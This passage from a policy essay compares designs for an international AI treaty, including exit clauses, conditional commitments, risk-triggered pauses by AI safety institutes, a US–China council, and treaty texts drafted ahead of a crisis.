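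Past exit clauses have also caused disputes. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty still reject North Korea's use of that treaty's exit clause. A fixed end date has a different weakness, because companies that expect the cap to lapse can spend the last months preparing a rush of new development. Finke accepts these problems and would drop the exit clause if no country outside the agreement could build frontier AI.

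Governments could instead make commitments that take effect only when others join. No country would have to restrain itself first, or give anything up if too few joined. The main weakness is that each may wait for the others. Requiring a certain number of members would also suit AI badly, because forty ratifications without the United States or China would achieve little. A better rule would name the countries that must join for the limit to work, although any of them could then keep the agreement from taking effect.

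Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty whose restrictions would depend on how dangerous a model is rather than on the treaty's membership. A network of AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could pause their development if the risks were unacceptable. Governments might accept this more readily than an immediate ban because it would restrict little until auditors found a problem. However, Britain's institute has said that current tests cannot certify that a model is safe. Tests can also exaggerate the danger, since a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. A government whose leading company faced a pause would therefore have grounds to dispute the result.

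A small group could also begin alone and admit others later. Scher and colleagues would give control to a council of the United States and China, which could change the rules quickly and add members over time. The two countries would use access to computing and, if necessary, sanctions to get others to join. This avoids slow negotiations over a text that everyone accepts, but later members would have to accept rules they did not write. Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries had little say in the new rules after the financial crisis, even though the crisis had hurt them too. Critics of the nuclear treaties similarly complain of a permanent division between insiders and outsiders. A group that began without the two leading powers would have a bigger problem because its rules would not bind them, just as the bans on landmines and cluster munitions do not bind the powers that stayed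 out.

Technical cooperation can continue while diplomats disagree. The network of AI safety institutes survived the refusals in Paris, and scientists from the United States, China and other countries have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. US Treasury Secretary Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the new US–China dialogue should include exchanging methods for testing models before release. Such channels preserve personal contacts and a common vocabulary that negotiators would otherwise have to rebuild.

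The institutes cannot, however, stop a company from releasing a model. Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving them more money and a formal role in handling crises, which would make them more useful but also more political. Governments have tolerated the network partly because it makes no rules, and a network that could order a shutdown might not survive its members' next dispute.

Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to prepare treaty texts to adopt quickly after a disaster. Negotiators would settle the main duties in advance, leave some parts adjustable to the kind of crisis, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. A full draft existed years before governments were ready to agree, which shortened the final negotiations. Scher and colleagues have already drafted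 a complete AI treaty and a plan for introducing it in stages.

A nearly complete treaty text does not guarantee agreement, even after a crisis. The United States rejected the draft biological weapons protocol, which was nearly complete, in July 2001. That autumn, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. In December, the United States proposed ending the mandate of the group negotiating the protocol. The attack had not changed its objections to the protocol's expected effects.

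A prepared AI treaty would also become outdated quickly if it fixed a limit on computing power, because better training methods would make smaller runs more dangerous. Negotiators could instead agree only on how a technical body should set the limit. But the limit determines whose companies must stop, so governments might then argue about it during the emergency.
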